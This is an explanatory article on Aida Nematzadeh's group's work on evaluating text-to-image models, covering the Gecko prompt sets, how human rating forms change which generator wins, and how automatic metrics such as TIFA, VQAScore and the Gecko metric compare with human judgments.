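# Aida Nematzadeh's work on evaluating text-to-image models: Gecko and numerical reasoning

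## Background: how image generators are scored, and what Nematzadeh's group questioned

Text-to-image models, or image generators, produce a picture from a written description called a prompt. The first example in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a prompt for a cartoon of a cat that is dressed as a professor and is at work on a book called "what if a cat wrote a book". Suppose one generator draws a cartoon cat in a gown, holding a pen, but garbles the title, while another spells the title correctly but draws a photorealistic cat. It is not obvious which image matches the prompt better, and people's answers may depend on how they are asked.

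That study is called Gecko. A companion study, *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024), known as GeckoNum, covers only numbers and quantities. Both studies come from teams at Google DeepMind, first appeared in 2024, and list Aida Nematzadeh as last author.

The property being scored is prompt-image alignment, or how far an image shows what its prompt asks for. It is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values. In one of their rating forms, Wiles and colleagues ask people "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" and define consistency as how well the image matches the text. Details the prompt leaves open, such as a cat's breed or a gown's colour, do not affect consistency.

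Alignment also differs from image quality, and *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as needing separate measures. FID, one of the most common measures of quality, compares the features that a pretrained image classifier extracts from generated images with those from real ones. FID does not use the prompt. A lifelike image of a tabby asleep on a lectern would look superb but fail most of the cat prompt, while a crude doodle could satisfy all of it.

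### Prompts, ratings and metrics

In *Leveraging Cognitive Science to Unravel the Complexities of Generative Models*, a lecture in Athens, Nematzadeh (2024) divides evaluation into three tasks. Researchers choose a set of prompts and generate images from them with several models. They collect human judgments of the images. Then, because human ratings are slow and expensive to gather, they develop an automatic metric, a program that scores how well an image matches its prompt. They use the human ratings to judge which model is better and whether the metric can be trusted.

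Before 2024, most prompt sets were either small ones written to show off a new generator or, later, ones pooled from existing material. Google's researchers wrote DrawBench for the generator Imagen and PartiPrompts for Parti. Hu and colleagues later assembled TIFA v1.0, a benchmark of 4,081 prompts, from 2,000 captions of ordinary photographs plus prompts from DrawBench, PartiPrompts and PaintSkills. Pooling produces a large set but gives little control over what the prompts test. By Hu and colleagues' own count, the TIFA v1.0 prompts mention objects 7,854 times, counts 986 times, materials 209 times and shapes 69 times, so a generator that was very bad at shapes would lose almost nothing on its average score.

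Human evaluation methods varied. A rating template, the form in which raters give their judgment, can be a Likert template (one rating from 1 to 5 for the whole image), a list of yes-or-no questions about the image, or a side-by-side choice between two generators' images. The comparison below, from Wiles and colleagues, covers the sets already named, plus DSG1K, which draws on ten existing datasets, and HEIM, a broad benchmark that also reuses existing prompts. TIFA160 is the subset of TIFA prompts that people rated.

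| Dataset | Prompts rated | Rating template | Ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 200 | Side-by-side | 25 |
| PartiPrompts | about 1,600 | Side-by-side | 5 |
| PaintSkills | 150 | Likert | 5 |
| TIFA160 | 160 | Likert | 2 |
| DSG1K | about 1,060 | Questions | 3 |
| HEIM | 708 | Likert | about 5.4 |

Each dataset uses exactly one rating template, so when two datasets favour different generators, nobody can tell whether the prompts or the templates caused the disagreement. With single-image ratings, researchers usually averaged the scores and compared the means without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

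For the third job, researchers usually checked whether a metric's scores correlated with human ratings of the same images. This check is sensible but narrow. Someone choosing between two generators needs a metric that identifies the better one, which is somewhat different from scoring individual images in roughly the right order.

### How the automatic metrics work

**CLIPScore.** The oldest of the metrics that matter here began as a way to grade image captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version they used. Training pushes the vectors of a true image-caption pair to point in similar directions and the vectors of mismatched pairs to point apart. The metric then needs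 only the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text vector, image vector), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to 0 to 1, so an image and text with a cosine of 0.3 score 0.75. To judge an image generator instead of a caption writer, one keeps the text fixed and varies the image.

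CLIPScore is fast (about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card) and needs no human-written reference to compare against. It also usually catches a plainly wrong object. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", it scored the true one higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Hu and colleagues call the metric unreliable because CLIP is weak at counting and at reasoning about how the parts of a scene fit together. A cat writing a book and a cat sitting next to one may well get similar scores. A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with the image.

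**TIFA.** Hu and colleagues replaced the single comparison with a quiz. Their worked example is the prompt "A photo of three dogs."

1. A language model, GPT-3, reads the prompt along with 15 hand-made examples of the task. It extracts the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs" and sorts each into one of 12 categories, so that "three" falls under counting.
2. For each element it writes two questions with answer choices. For "three" these are "are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "how many dogs are there?" (1, 2, 3 or 4).
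3. A second language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone. Questions on which the two models disagree are dropped by the program. Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the survivors by hand and found 7 unreasonable.
4. A visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about images, looks at the generated picture and picks an answer to each question. The score is the share it gets right.

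On the cat prompt, an image that passes three of five such questions scores 0.6, and the two failed questions show what it got wrong. TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, where 1 would mean that the metric and people ranked the images in the same order. TIFA's weakness is that errors can arise in both writing and answering the questions. If the language model writes no question about the professor outfit, an image without the outfit loses no points, and if the VQA model cannot read lettering, it may mark a correct title as a failure.

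Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), which Jaemin Cho and colleagues published later in 2023, is a similar method. It breaks the prompt into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then writes questions from that list. According to Kajić and colleagues, every answer should be "yes" if the image is accurate. People can answer the same questions in place of the VQA model, so DSG also became a template for human ratings. Jordi Pont-Tuset and Su Wang co-wrote both the DSG and Gecko papers.

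VNLI, from Michal Yarom and colleagues, scores images without using questions. It adapts natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by replacing the first sentence with an image. Yarom's group fine-tuned a model on matching and mismatching images and texts, so that it takes in an image and a prompt and returns one score. Training directly on the task is an advantage, but Wiles and colleagues worry that such a model may do worse on kinds of prompts and images that its training did not cover. The model also doesn't explain its score.

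VQAScore, which Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a VQA model but asks it only one question, in effect whether the image shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Asking a single question avoids badly written ones, and a probability can reflect a near miss that a right-or-wrong answer would hide. But a score of 0.4 for the cat image would not show whether the outfit or the title lowered it.

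### Nematzadeh's approach and the group's thesis

Before working on these problems, Nematzadeh took a master's degree and a PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto under Suzanne Stevenson and Afsaneh Fazly, according to Private AI's *ML Model Evaluations & Multimodal Learning* (2022), an interview by a privacy-software company. Her doctoral work used computational models to study how children learn, represent and search for the meanings of words. She then did a postdoc at Berkeley with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. The episode notes for the Jay Shah Podcast's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describe her as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind who develops evaluation methods that detect models' failures and guide improvements.

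Her role in the two papers is less clear than her post. Gecko has 14 authors and GeckoNum has seven, six of whom also worked on Gecko. Nematzadeh and Olivia Wiles are Gecko's corresponding authors. Author order and corresponding authorship don't show who had which idea, so the findings are best credited to the teams.

Her talks are a better guide to her own view. In her Athens slides, she first notes that outsiders often do not know the details of a generative model or its training data. She then points to cognitive scientists, who "study humans as a black box by designing tasks to examine their behavior." She suggests that researchers can study a model in the same way, by choosing inputs carefully and observing its outputs.

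One example in the lecture is SVO-Probes, an earlier dataset by Nematzadeh and colleagues that tests whether models understand verbs. In the usual test, image retrieval, a model ranks pictures by how well they fit a sentence such as "A person is riding a horse." A model can often succeed just by spotting the horse. SVO-Probes pairs the sentence with one picture that fits and one that doesn't, and the model has to accept the first and reject the second.

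Nematzadeh raised the same concern in 2022, when she told Private AI that a model can do well on a benchmark without the ability it is supposed to test, because the model may pick up on spurious correlations. She said one remedy is to use datasets with more controlled contents. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop talk, *On Evaluating Neural Representations*, she also calls for strong baselines and for measuring real-world performance directly instead of relying on benchmarks.

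The black-box approach can locate a failure quite precisely without revealing its cause. A generator that miscounts cats might have seen too few captions with numbers, or its architecture might handle numbers badly. The analogy with people is also loose, because psychologists have no record of everything a child has heard, whereas Kajić and colleagues could report the size and training data of several of Google's own generators. For closed models from other companies, though, designed tasks may be all that an outside researcher has.

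Gecko applies this kind of scrutiny to evaluation itself. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues had already shown that the design of the rating form and the raters' knowledge can change the results when people evaluate machine-written text. Nematzadeh's group argues that the same is true of images, so a ranking of generators or metrics based on one prompt set, one rating template or one use of a metric may not hold for another. TIFA's lead over CLIPScore, for instance, is based on Likert ratings of 160 prompts.

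The paper illustrates such a conflict with the cat prompt. The second of two generators scores higher on the Likert ratings, the first scores higher under the word-level template (raters mark each word of the prompt as matched, unmatched or unsure), and the two tie under the other two templates. Disagreements on single prompts could cancel out over a thousand prompts. To find out whether they do, Wiles and colleagues had people rate images from the same four generators under all four templates, on two different sets of prompts.

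## Human ratings: how prompts and rating forms change the verdict

Wiles and colleagues call their collection of about 2,000 prompts Gecko2K. Half of it, Gecko(R), comes from older datasets. The researchers wrote the other half, Gecko(S), for the study, one skill at a time.

### Two ways to choose prompts

Gecko(R) draws on the same ten datasets as DSG1K, whose prompts were chosen at random and capped at 200 characters. Wiles and colleagues instead had a language model tag each prompt with the skills it calls for. They gave extra weight to prompts with rare skills, such as lettering, shapes and landmarks, and dropped the length limit. Of the resulting 1,000 prompts, 175 are longer than 200 characters, and the longest has 570. The mix is still uneven, because reweighting can't add kinds of prompts that the datasets lack, and the tagging model makes mistakes.

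Gecko(S) covers 12 skills split into 36 sub-skills. For lettering, the group chose the length of the text and whether it should be English or gibberish, then gave a language model a few examples and had it write matching captions, which people checked. One prompt is for graffiti reading "fluff floop floof!", a phrase that is unlikely to be in a generator's training data.

Some sub-skills come from psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the word interferes. The Gecko(S) version is a prompt such as "Text saying 'blue' in green letters". Psychologists usually time people on this task, but Gecko(S) tests only whether the picture is right. Another sub-skill uses large shapes built from small ones, such as a letter H made of smaller letters S, which psychologists use to study attention to wholes and parts. These prompts are useful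 because they separate things that normally go together, like the word "blue" and the colour blue.

Some sub-skills have few prompts, though. The language-complexity skill has only 19 negation prompts (such as "a belt buckle with no belt"), too few to conclude much about negation.

### One prompt, four rating forms

The study compared four generators: SD1.5 and SDXL (two versions of the open model Stable Diffusion), and Google's Muse and Imagen. All four are now well behind the best generators, so their ranking matters less than whether it changes with the rating form.

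Forty crowdsourced raters gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours, or roughly a minute and a half per answer. Three raters judged each item. They gave 72,000 answers rating single images from four generators on 2,000 prompts with three templates, and another 36,000 comparing the six pairs of generators side by side on the same prompts.

The single-image templates are Likert, word-level and DSG(H). In DSG(H), people answer yes-or-no questions that the DSG method generates. The two imagined cat pictures from the background section show how the templates can produce different ratings. Picture A is a cartoon with a garbled title, and Picture B has the right title but looks like a photograph. The scores below are invented for illustration.

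- Word-level: the prompt has 20 words, seven of them in the title. If the score is the share of matched words, A loses the title and gets 0.65, while B loses only "cartoon" and gets 0.95.
- DSG(H): the five questions for this prompt include one about the cartoon style and one about the title. Each picture fails one question, so both score 0.8.
- Likert: the rater has to decide how much a title counts against a style. Someone who cares more about style might give A a 4 and B a 3, which become 0.75 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
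- Side-by-side: each rater picks A, B or Unsure, and the majority of three decides.

The same two pictures can therefore produce a win for B, a tie or a win for A, depending on the rating form, even if no rater misreads either picture. The word-level form gives the title seven times the weight of the style, DSG(H) gives them equal weight, and the other two forms let the rater decide how to weight them.

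### How far raters agreed

Wiles and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Each range below covers the four generators, or the six pairs of generators for side-by-side ratings.

| Template | Gecko(R) | Gecko(S) |
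|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| DSG(H) | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Likert | 0.36 to 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Side-by-side | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.60 |

The lowest value, 0.36, is for Likert ratings of SD1.5, and Wiles and colleagues tentatively attribute it to that model's poorer images. They conclude that the two fine-grained forms, word-level and DSG(H), are the most reliable. The Gecko(S) results clearly support this, but on Gecko(R) raters agreed more under Likert than under DSG(H) for both Muse and SDXL.

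Part of the word-level advantage may also come from what counts as an item. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had raters mark each word in an image as right or wrong. From the same ratings, agreement was 0.89 on the image's overall score and 0.96 on the individual words and gaps. Breaking a judgment into small, mostly easy pieces raises alpha even when raters see the image the same way as before.

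On a given prompt set, every side-by-side figure is lower than every word-level and DSG(H) figure. By contrast, *TIT-Score* (2025), a study of long prompts, chose pairwise comparison on the grounds that absolute scales are subjective and unreliable. *TIT-Score* let its 15 raters declare a tie, whereas the Gecko form offered only left, right or Unsure. A rater who finds two images equally good isn't really unsure, and may pick one anyway. No source tests whether this explains Gecko's low figures, but it seems likely to account for some of the disagreement.

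### Which generator is better?

SDXL has the highest average score on Gecko(R) under all three single-image templates. On word-level ratings, for instance, it scores 0.87 to Muse's 0.84. That gap might be luck, because scores have standard deviations of about 0.2 across prompts.

To check, Wiles and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on differences between paired scores:

1. For each prompt, subtract one generator's score from the other's and set aside any zeros.
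2. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the prompts that each generator won. With differences of +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.5, the first generator has ranks 1, 3 and 4, for a total of 8, and the second has a total of 2.
4. Work out how often totals at least this uneven would arise if the generators were equally good.

They name the generator with the higher mean as the winner only if that probability is below 0.001. For side-by-side ratings, they score each prompt as +1, −1 or 0 and follow a similar procedure. This strict threshold should make false winners rare, even across the study's 48 comparisons, but it also produces more ties. A tie means only that the test found no clear difference.

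The table gives the winner for each pair, with a dash for no significant difference. The first four columns of results are for Gecko(R).

| Pair | Word-level | Likert | DSG(H) | Side-by-side | Gecko(S), all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, Muse | Muse | – | – | Imagen | Muse |
| Imagen, SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | – | Imagen | – |
| Imagen, SD1.5 | SD1.5 | SD1.5 | Imagen | Imagen | Imagen |
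| Muse, SDXL | – | SDXL | – | – | Muse (side-by-side: –) |
| Muse, SD1.5 | – | Muse | Muse | Muse | Muse |
| SDXL, SD1.5 | SDXL | – | SDXL | SDXL | SDXL |

SDXL's lead over Muse on Gecko(R) appears only in the Likert ratings. The clearest reversal is between Imagen and Muse. On Gecko(R), word-level ratings put Muse ahead, side-by-side ratings put Imagen ahead, and the other two templates show no difference. Both leads have p-values below 0.001, so a team that collected only one kind of rating could have reported either model as the winner, depending on the template. On Gecko(S), all four templates put Muse ahead.

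Imagen also has contradictory results against SDXL and SD1.5 on Gecko(R), winning under one template and losing under another. Gecko(S) has no such contradictions.

Two oddities make the Gecko(R) results harder to trust. Under Likert, SD1.5 has a higher average than Muse (0.67 to 0.61), yet the significance comparison puts Muse ahead. Wiles and colleagues also report that raters chose Unsure more often for Google's generators, in 44% of word-level ratings for Imagen and 41% for Muse, against 20% for SDXL and 13% for SD1.5. The averages and the paired tests may therefore not cover the same prompts, which could explain the Likert mismatch. Word-level comparisons between Google's generators and the other two deserve some caution.

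Even when templates give the same overall winner, they often differ on individual prompts. Wiles and colleagues used each of the three single-image templates to predict which of two images people would choose side by side. The predictions from all three were right about 71% of the time on average, even though the group had already selected the prompts for high agreement.

An overall winner can also hide differences between skills. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) reused about 18,000 side-by-side human ratings from Gecko(S). To estimate which generator was better on each prompt, they first fitted a statistical model to many scores from an AI judge, then calibrated it with a tenth of the human ratings. Many of Imagen's clear wins over Muse involved lettering, while a substantial share of Muse's wins involved counting.

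On the word-level averages, however, Muse led the other generators in lettering by at least 0.1. Both results can be true, since Imagen could win by a wide margin on some lettering prompts and lose on most. But someone choosing a generator for posters would pick a different one depending on which analysis they used.

### Filtering for reliable prompts

Wiles and colleagues suspected that some conflicts came from the prompts. "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" is hard to rate for anyone who has never seen the Scottish soft drink, and people differ on what makes a sculpture "futuristic". So they picked out the prompts they call reliable.

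The researchers measured how much raters' scores varied on every prompt, for each generator and each single-image template. A prompt passed if its variance was less than half the largest for that generator and template, and they kept only prompts that passed for all four generators under all three templates. After also removing cases where every Likert rating was Unsure, they had 531 reliable prompts from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S).

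The selection did not use side-by-side ratings, so they offer a fair check on it. Average side-by-side agreement rose only slightly on Gecko(R), from 0.45 to 0.47. For Gecko(S), the paper's main text gives a rise from 0.49 to 0.54, but the pair-by-pair figures in its appendix show a similar rise from a higher starting point, from an average of 0.55 to 0.62.

The filter only partly resolves the templates' disagreements over model ordering. On the reliable Gecko(S) prompts, all four templates give the same result for all six model pairs, up from five on the full set. On the reliable Gecko(R) prompts, the templates no longer contradict each other on Imagen and Muse, since two put Muse ahead and two show no difference. The other two contradictions remain, with Imagen losing to both SDXL and SD1.5 on word-level and Likert ratings but beating both on side-by-side ratings. On DSG(H), Imagen still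 beats SD1.5 and now also beats SDXL, where the full set showed no difference, so the conflict over SDXL has grown.

Pooling the two reliable sets removes every contradiction, so Wiles and colleagues recommend the pooled set. However, 58% of its prompts come from Gecko(S), where the templates had few conflicts to begin with, which probably explains some of the pooled set's consistency.

Wiles and colleagues concede that the filter removes some meaningful prompts and may leave easier ones. Their comparison of extreme cases supports this concern. On Gecko(R), the 34 prompts with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters and the 34 with the most disagreement averaged 173. On Gecko(S), the averages were 21 and 82. The high-agreement prompts include ones like "five cats", while the high-disagreement prompts include a paragraph about a snowboarder that specifies the tracks, a rock, a tree and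 the colours of the clothes. A filter based on agreement will therefore tend to remove long, detailed prompts, which give generators the most chances to fail.

This could also skew the rankings. Maia Polo and colleagues found that SD1.5 does relatively better on shorter Gecko(S) prompts, so a filtered set may favor weak generators. SDXL's word-level lead over SD1.5 on Gecko(R) disappears on the reliable prompts, which is consistent with this. But cutting the number of prompts nearly in half would weaken any test, so this result is only suggestive.

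Raters may also agree less about negation. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts about what an image should and should not contain, 36 raters labelled 600 images. Their agreement, on a similar chance-corrected measure, was 0.60 for negated statements and 0.73 for affirmative ones. Wiles and colleagues don't list negation as a cause of unreliable prompts, but a filter like theirs would probably remove prompts with negation more often than others.

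A deeper problem is that agreement doesn't show that a rating is right. For the prompt "A church without a steeple", the DSG method wrote both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?" Careful raters looking at a correct image would all answer no to the first, and the image would lose marks for it. They would agree perfectly on a wrong score. (A prompt for a bridge with no cars runs into the same fault.)

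Disagreement between raters can also be misleading. For one prompt, which called for more shirts than pizzas, three raters seemed to agree that the image had the quantities wrong, but the word-level form recorded a disagreement because they marked different words as unmatched.

### Changing the form instead of the prompts

Eldesokey and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia found a way to keep some of the hard prompts. Using prompts from Gecko, they gave raters images of landmarks, artistic styles and named products or characters, with a yes-or-no question about each. Raters answered Unsure 63% of the time. The team then showed three reference pictures beside each image, so that a rater who had never heard of Irn-Bru could see a bottle of it, and the share of Unsure answers fell to 2.5%.

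The effect on agreement was less certain. Alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57 with reference pictures, and to 0.64 when raters graded the similarity instead of answering yes or no, but the confidence intervals overlap. The same six raters judged 30 prompts in each comparison. All had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, so crowd workers might do worse. Still, the fall in Unsure answers is large enough to suggest that missing knowledge, which is fixable, causes much of the trouble with such prompts.

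Nematzadeh's group took a similar approach to diversity, meaning how much a generator's images vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), Albuquerque, Ktena and five colleagues, including Wiles, Kajić and Nematzadeh, argue that "which set is more diverse?" has no clear answer until one names an attribute. For example, eight roses in eight colours are diverse in colour, while eight kinds of red flower are diverse in species.

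They tested this on images with a known answer, something the four-template study lacked. For ten pairs of a concept and an attribute, they generated sets that varied in the attribute, in the concept or in both, and asked raters to compare them side by side. With sets of eight images, the results were:

| What the form asked for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Overall diversity, no attribute named | 26.7% |
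| Diversity in a named attribute | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | 77.9% |

The first figure is about what guessing would give. Naming the attribute doubled it, and the counting step gave raters a small task with a checkable answer, so they no longer had to rely on a vague impression.

The answer key was not perfect. The prompts for one supposedly diverse set of chairs named different materials, but the chairs looked alike, and every rater counted only three or four materials. The raters contradicted the key but were arguably right.

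The main study used 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apple and colour, and five generators: Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. Twenty raters gave 24,591 answers, including pilot runs. The paper describes ten comparisons per concept for each pair of generators, with five raters per comparison. Taken literally, this design would yield 43,000 answers, so raters presumably judged fewer comparisons than the paper describes.

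Alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of generators, far higher than the 0.39 to 0.60 for side-by-side ratings in Gecko. Raters judged different properties in the two studies, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that side-by-side ratings can be reliable. The form here named one attribute, had raters count first and let them answer "equally diverse".

To rank the generators, Albuquerque and colleagues compared them in pairs, counted how many concepts each one won, and tested whether the split differed from 50:50 at the 95% confidence level. No generator significantly beat Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, and neither Imagen 2.5 nor Muse 2.2 significantly beat any other generator.

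## Automatic metrics: how the Gecko metric works and how far it can be trusted

Collecting human ratings on this scale is too slow for comparing many versions of a generator, so Wiles and colleagues also built the automatic Gecko metric. It follows TIFA's basic design but writes, filters and scores the questions differently.

### From prompt to score

1. A language model marks the words that someone could check against an image. In "A red colored dog", it marks "red colored" and "dog".
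2. The model writes a question and a correct answer for each marked word. For "A horse and several cows feed on hay", the questions include "is there a horse?" and "are there several cows?". Marking the words first makes the model less likely to skip parts of a long prompt.
3. A second language model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, scores each question and answer against the prompt. The program drops any pair that scores below 0.005, such as a question about a farmer the prompt never mentions.
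4. The VQA model looks at the image and gives every possible answer a score.
5. The program turns these scores into one value per question and averages the values.

TIFA uses exact match for the last step:

score = (1/N) × Σ [1 if the VQA model's top answer is correct, otherwise 0]

Here N is the number of questions, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The Gecko metric also gives credit for how strongly the VQA model favours the correct answer:

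score = (1/N) × Σ [score of the correct answer ÷ sum of the scores of all answers]

Suppose an image has two yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for both. The VQA model assigns "yes" a likelihood of 0.90 on the first and 0.55 on the second, leaving 0.10 and 0.45 for "no". The exact-match score is 1.0, while the normalised score is (0.90 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.725. If the second likelihood for "yes" fell to 0.45, the exact-match score would drop to 0.5, but the normalised score would drop only to 0.675.

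This invented example uses likelihoods, but Wiles and colleagues describe the scores as negative log likelihoods, which are smaller for more likely answers. Taken literally, their description would reverse the metric, so that a correct answer with a likelihood of 0.90 would score only about 0.04. The description is presumably a mistake, since the metric's scores rise with human ratings.

### What each change added

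To test the changes, Wiles and colleagues rebuilt TIFA with two Google models, PaLM-2 to write the questions and PaLI to answer them. They then added the changes one at a time and measured the Pearson correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings.

| Version | Gecko(R), Likert | Gecko(R), word-level | Gecko(S), Likert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt TIFA | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| + marked words | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
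| + normalised scores | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| + question filter | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that the filter helps most, which holds for four of the six combinations of prompt set and single-image template. On Gecko(R), however, marking the words brought the largest gain against both word-level and DSG(H) ratings. Those templates check a prompt piece by piece, and Gecko(R) has many long prompts, so skipped details probably matter more there. The researchers always added the filter last, so the test doesn't show what it would do alone.

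The filter may matter less with newer models. It removed 13% of the questions generated with PaLM-2 but only 2% of those generated with Gemini Flash, a later Google model.

On TIFA160, the Gecko metric had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for the rebuilt TIFA. Wiles and colleagues argue that the gain came from the method, because both metrics used the same models. That seems right, but the original TIFA, which used GPT-3 and a different VQA model, had already reached 0.60. Changing TIFA's models therefore lowered its correlation by 0.17, almost as much as the 0.21 gained from the three improvements.

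### Scoring images, choosing between them and ranking generators

People use metrics to score one image, choose the better of two, and decide which generator is better overall. A metric can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Wiles and colleagues imagine a generator A that is far better than B on one prompt and very slightly worse on two others. A metric gives A's images 0.1 each and B's images 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. The metric scores the better image higher on every prompt, but it ranks the wrong generator first because B's average is 0.55 and A's is 0.1.

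The next table covers the first two tasks. The Likert columns give rank correlations with human ratings, and the side-by-side columns give the percentage of human choices that each metric predicted.

| Metric | Gecko(R), Likert | Gecko(R), side-by-side | Gecko(S), Likert | Gecko(S), side-by-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4 | 0.18 | 67.2 |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 64.3 | 0.25 | 70.7 |
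| TIFA (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.34 | 41.7 | 0.32 | 53.2 |
| DSG (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.47 | 49.6 | 0.45 | 58.1 |
| VNLI | 0.49 | 54.4 | 0.55 | 72.7 |
| Gecko (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.55 | 62.1 | 0.52 | 74.6 |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1 | 0.57 | 76.5 |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2 | 0.59 | 78.8 |

CLIP and its variant PyramidCLIP correlate only weakly with the Likert ratings, yet both beat TIFA and DSG at choosing between two images. Ties probably explain part of this. TIFA and DSG count correct answers, so two images that each pass four of five questions get the same score and can't be ranked. CLIP almost never gives two images the same score.

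Saxon (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, tested how well metrics order images by their errors and found a similar result. TIFA, DSG and other metrics built on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of errors that generators made naturally.

The fairest comparison between Gecko and VQAScore uses Gemini Flash for both. Gecko has the higher Likert correlation on both prompt sets. For side-by-side choices, VQAScore is slightly ahead on Gecko(R) and Gecko is ahead on Gecko(S). Wiles and colleagues state the reverse of this side-by-side result in their text, but a second table in their appendix, with slightly different figures, shows the same order as the table these results come from, so the mistake is probably in the text. Neither table gives margins of error, and the 0.9-point gap on Gecko(R) is too small to be strong evidence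 that VQAScore is better there.

When both metrics scored the same image higher, they matched the human choice more often than either metric did alone, at 81.0% of the time on Gecko(R) and 86.3% on Gecko(S). Combining them gives no result for pairs on which they disagree, which are probably the harder ones.

Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report for a later generator, describes a similar check on six stronger generators. VQAScore matched human ratings 80% of the time and Gecko 73.3%, and when the two metrics agreed, they matched human ratings 94.4% of the time. But VQAScore ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gecko on the weaker PaLI, which may explain the difference. Six generators also make only 15 pairs on each of the three prompt sets, so a few comparisons may account for the gap. Google used VQAScore for its main automatic results, though it kept the reliable Gecko prompts as one of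 its test sets.

To test how well the metrics rank generators, Wiles and colleagues compared them with the majority verdict of the four human rating templates on the pooled reliable prompts. The human ratings gave a clear winner in five of the six pairs of generators and a tie between Imagen and SDXL. The Gecko metric found all five winners but also declared SDXL the winner of the tied pair. TIFA, DSG, VNLI and VQAScore each found four winners. Across all six pairs, Gecko, TIFA and VNLI each got five right, so this test hardly separates them. CLIP did clearly worse and picked the loser in two pairs.

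The reference also favours prompts on which people agree, and these tend to be short. The metrics also predict people's choices better on such prompts. On Gecko(R), the PaLM-2 version of the Gecko metric predicted 62.1% of side-by-side choices on all prompts but 71.3% on the reliable ones. The metric's success at ranking generators may therefore not carry over to long, detailed prompts.

### When the questions mislead

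Machine-written questions can distort a metric's scores and human ratings in the same way. The word-level ratings showed that all four generators drew acceptable images for the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", but other scoring methods gave very different results for the same images.

| Scored by | Imagen | Muse | SDXL | SD1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, word-level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
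| People, DSG(H) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| DSG metric | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| VNLI | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gecko metric | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

As with the church without a steeple, the DSG method treated "yes" as the correct answer to a question about cars, which lowered the scores from both the human raters and the DSG metric. The Gecko metric did well here, but this is only one example that Wiles and colleagues chose.

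Another example shows that the Gecko metric can overrate an image. The prompt asked for the number 0 made of smaller circles. Raters gave SDXL's image 0 under the word-level template and 0.2 under Likert, but its Gecko metric score was 0.55. The metric's scores are more useful for comparing images than for measuring what percentage of the prompt an image gets right.

The best metric also depends on the skill being tested. Gecko follows human ratings most closely on complex language, DSG on prompts that combine several objects and attributes, and VNLI on named things such as landmarks and products.

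Wiles and colleagues answer three objections to their metric. The first is that the language model may invent questions. They labelled about 1,800 question-answer pairs by hand and found that the filter was right about 93% of the time on PaLM-2's questions. The filter removed 13% of the questions. If that is the share that were invented, keeping every question would be right 87% of the time, only about six percentage points below the filter's accuracy.

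They also consider whether the VQA model favours certain answers. When they gave Gemini Flash questions without an image, it answered "yes" only 20% of the time, so it isn't strongly biased towards "yes". They add that using several questions per score limits the effect of any one wrong answer, and that a biased model is equally biased for every input, so comparisons between images would still be valid.

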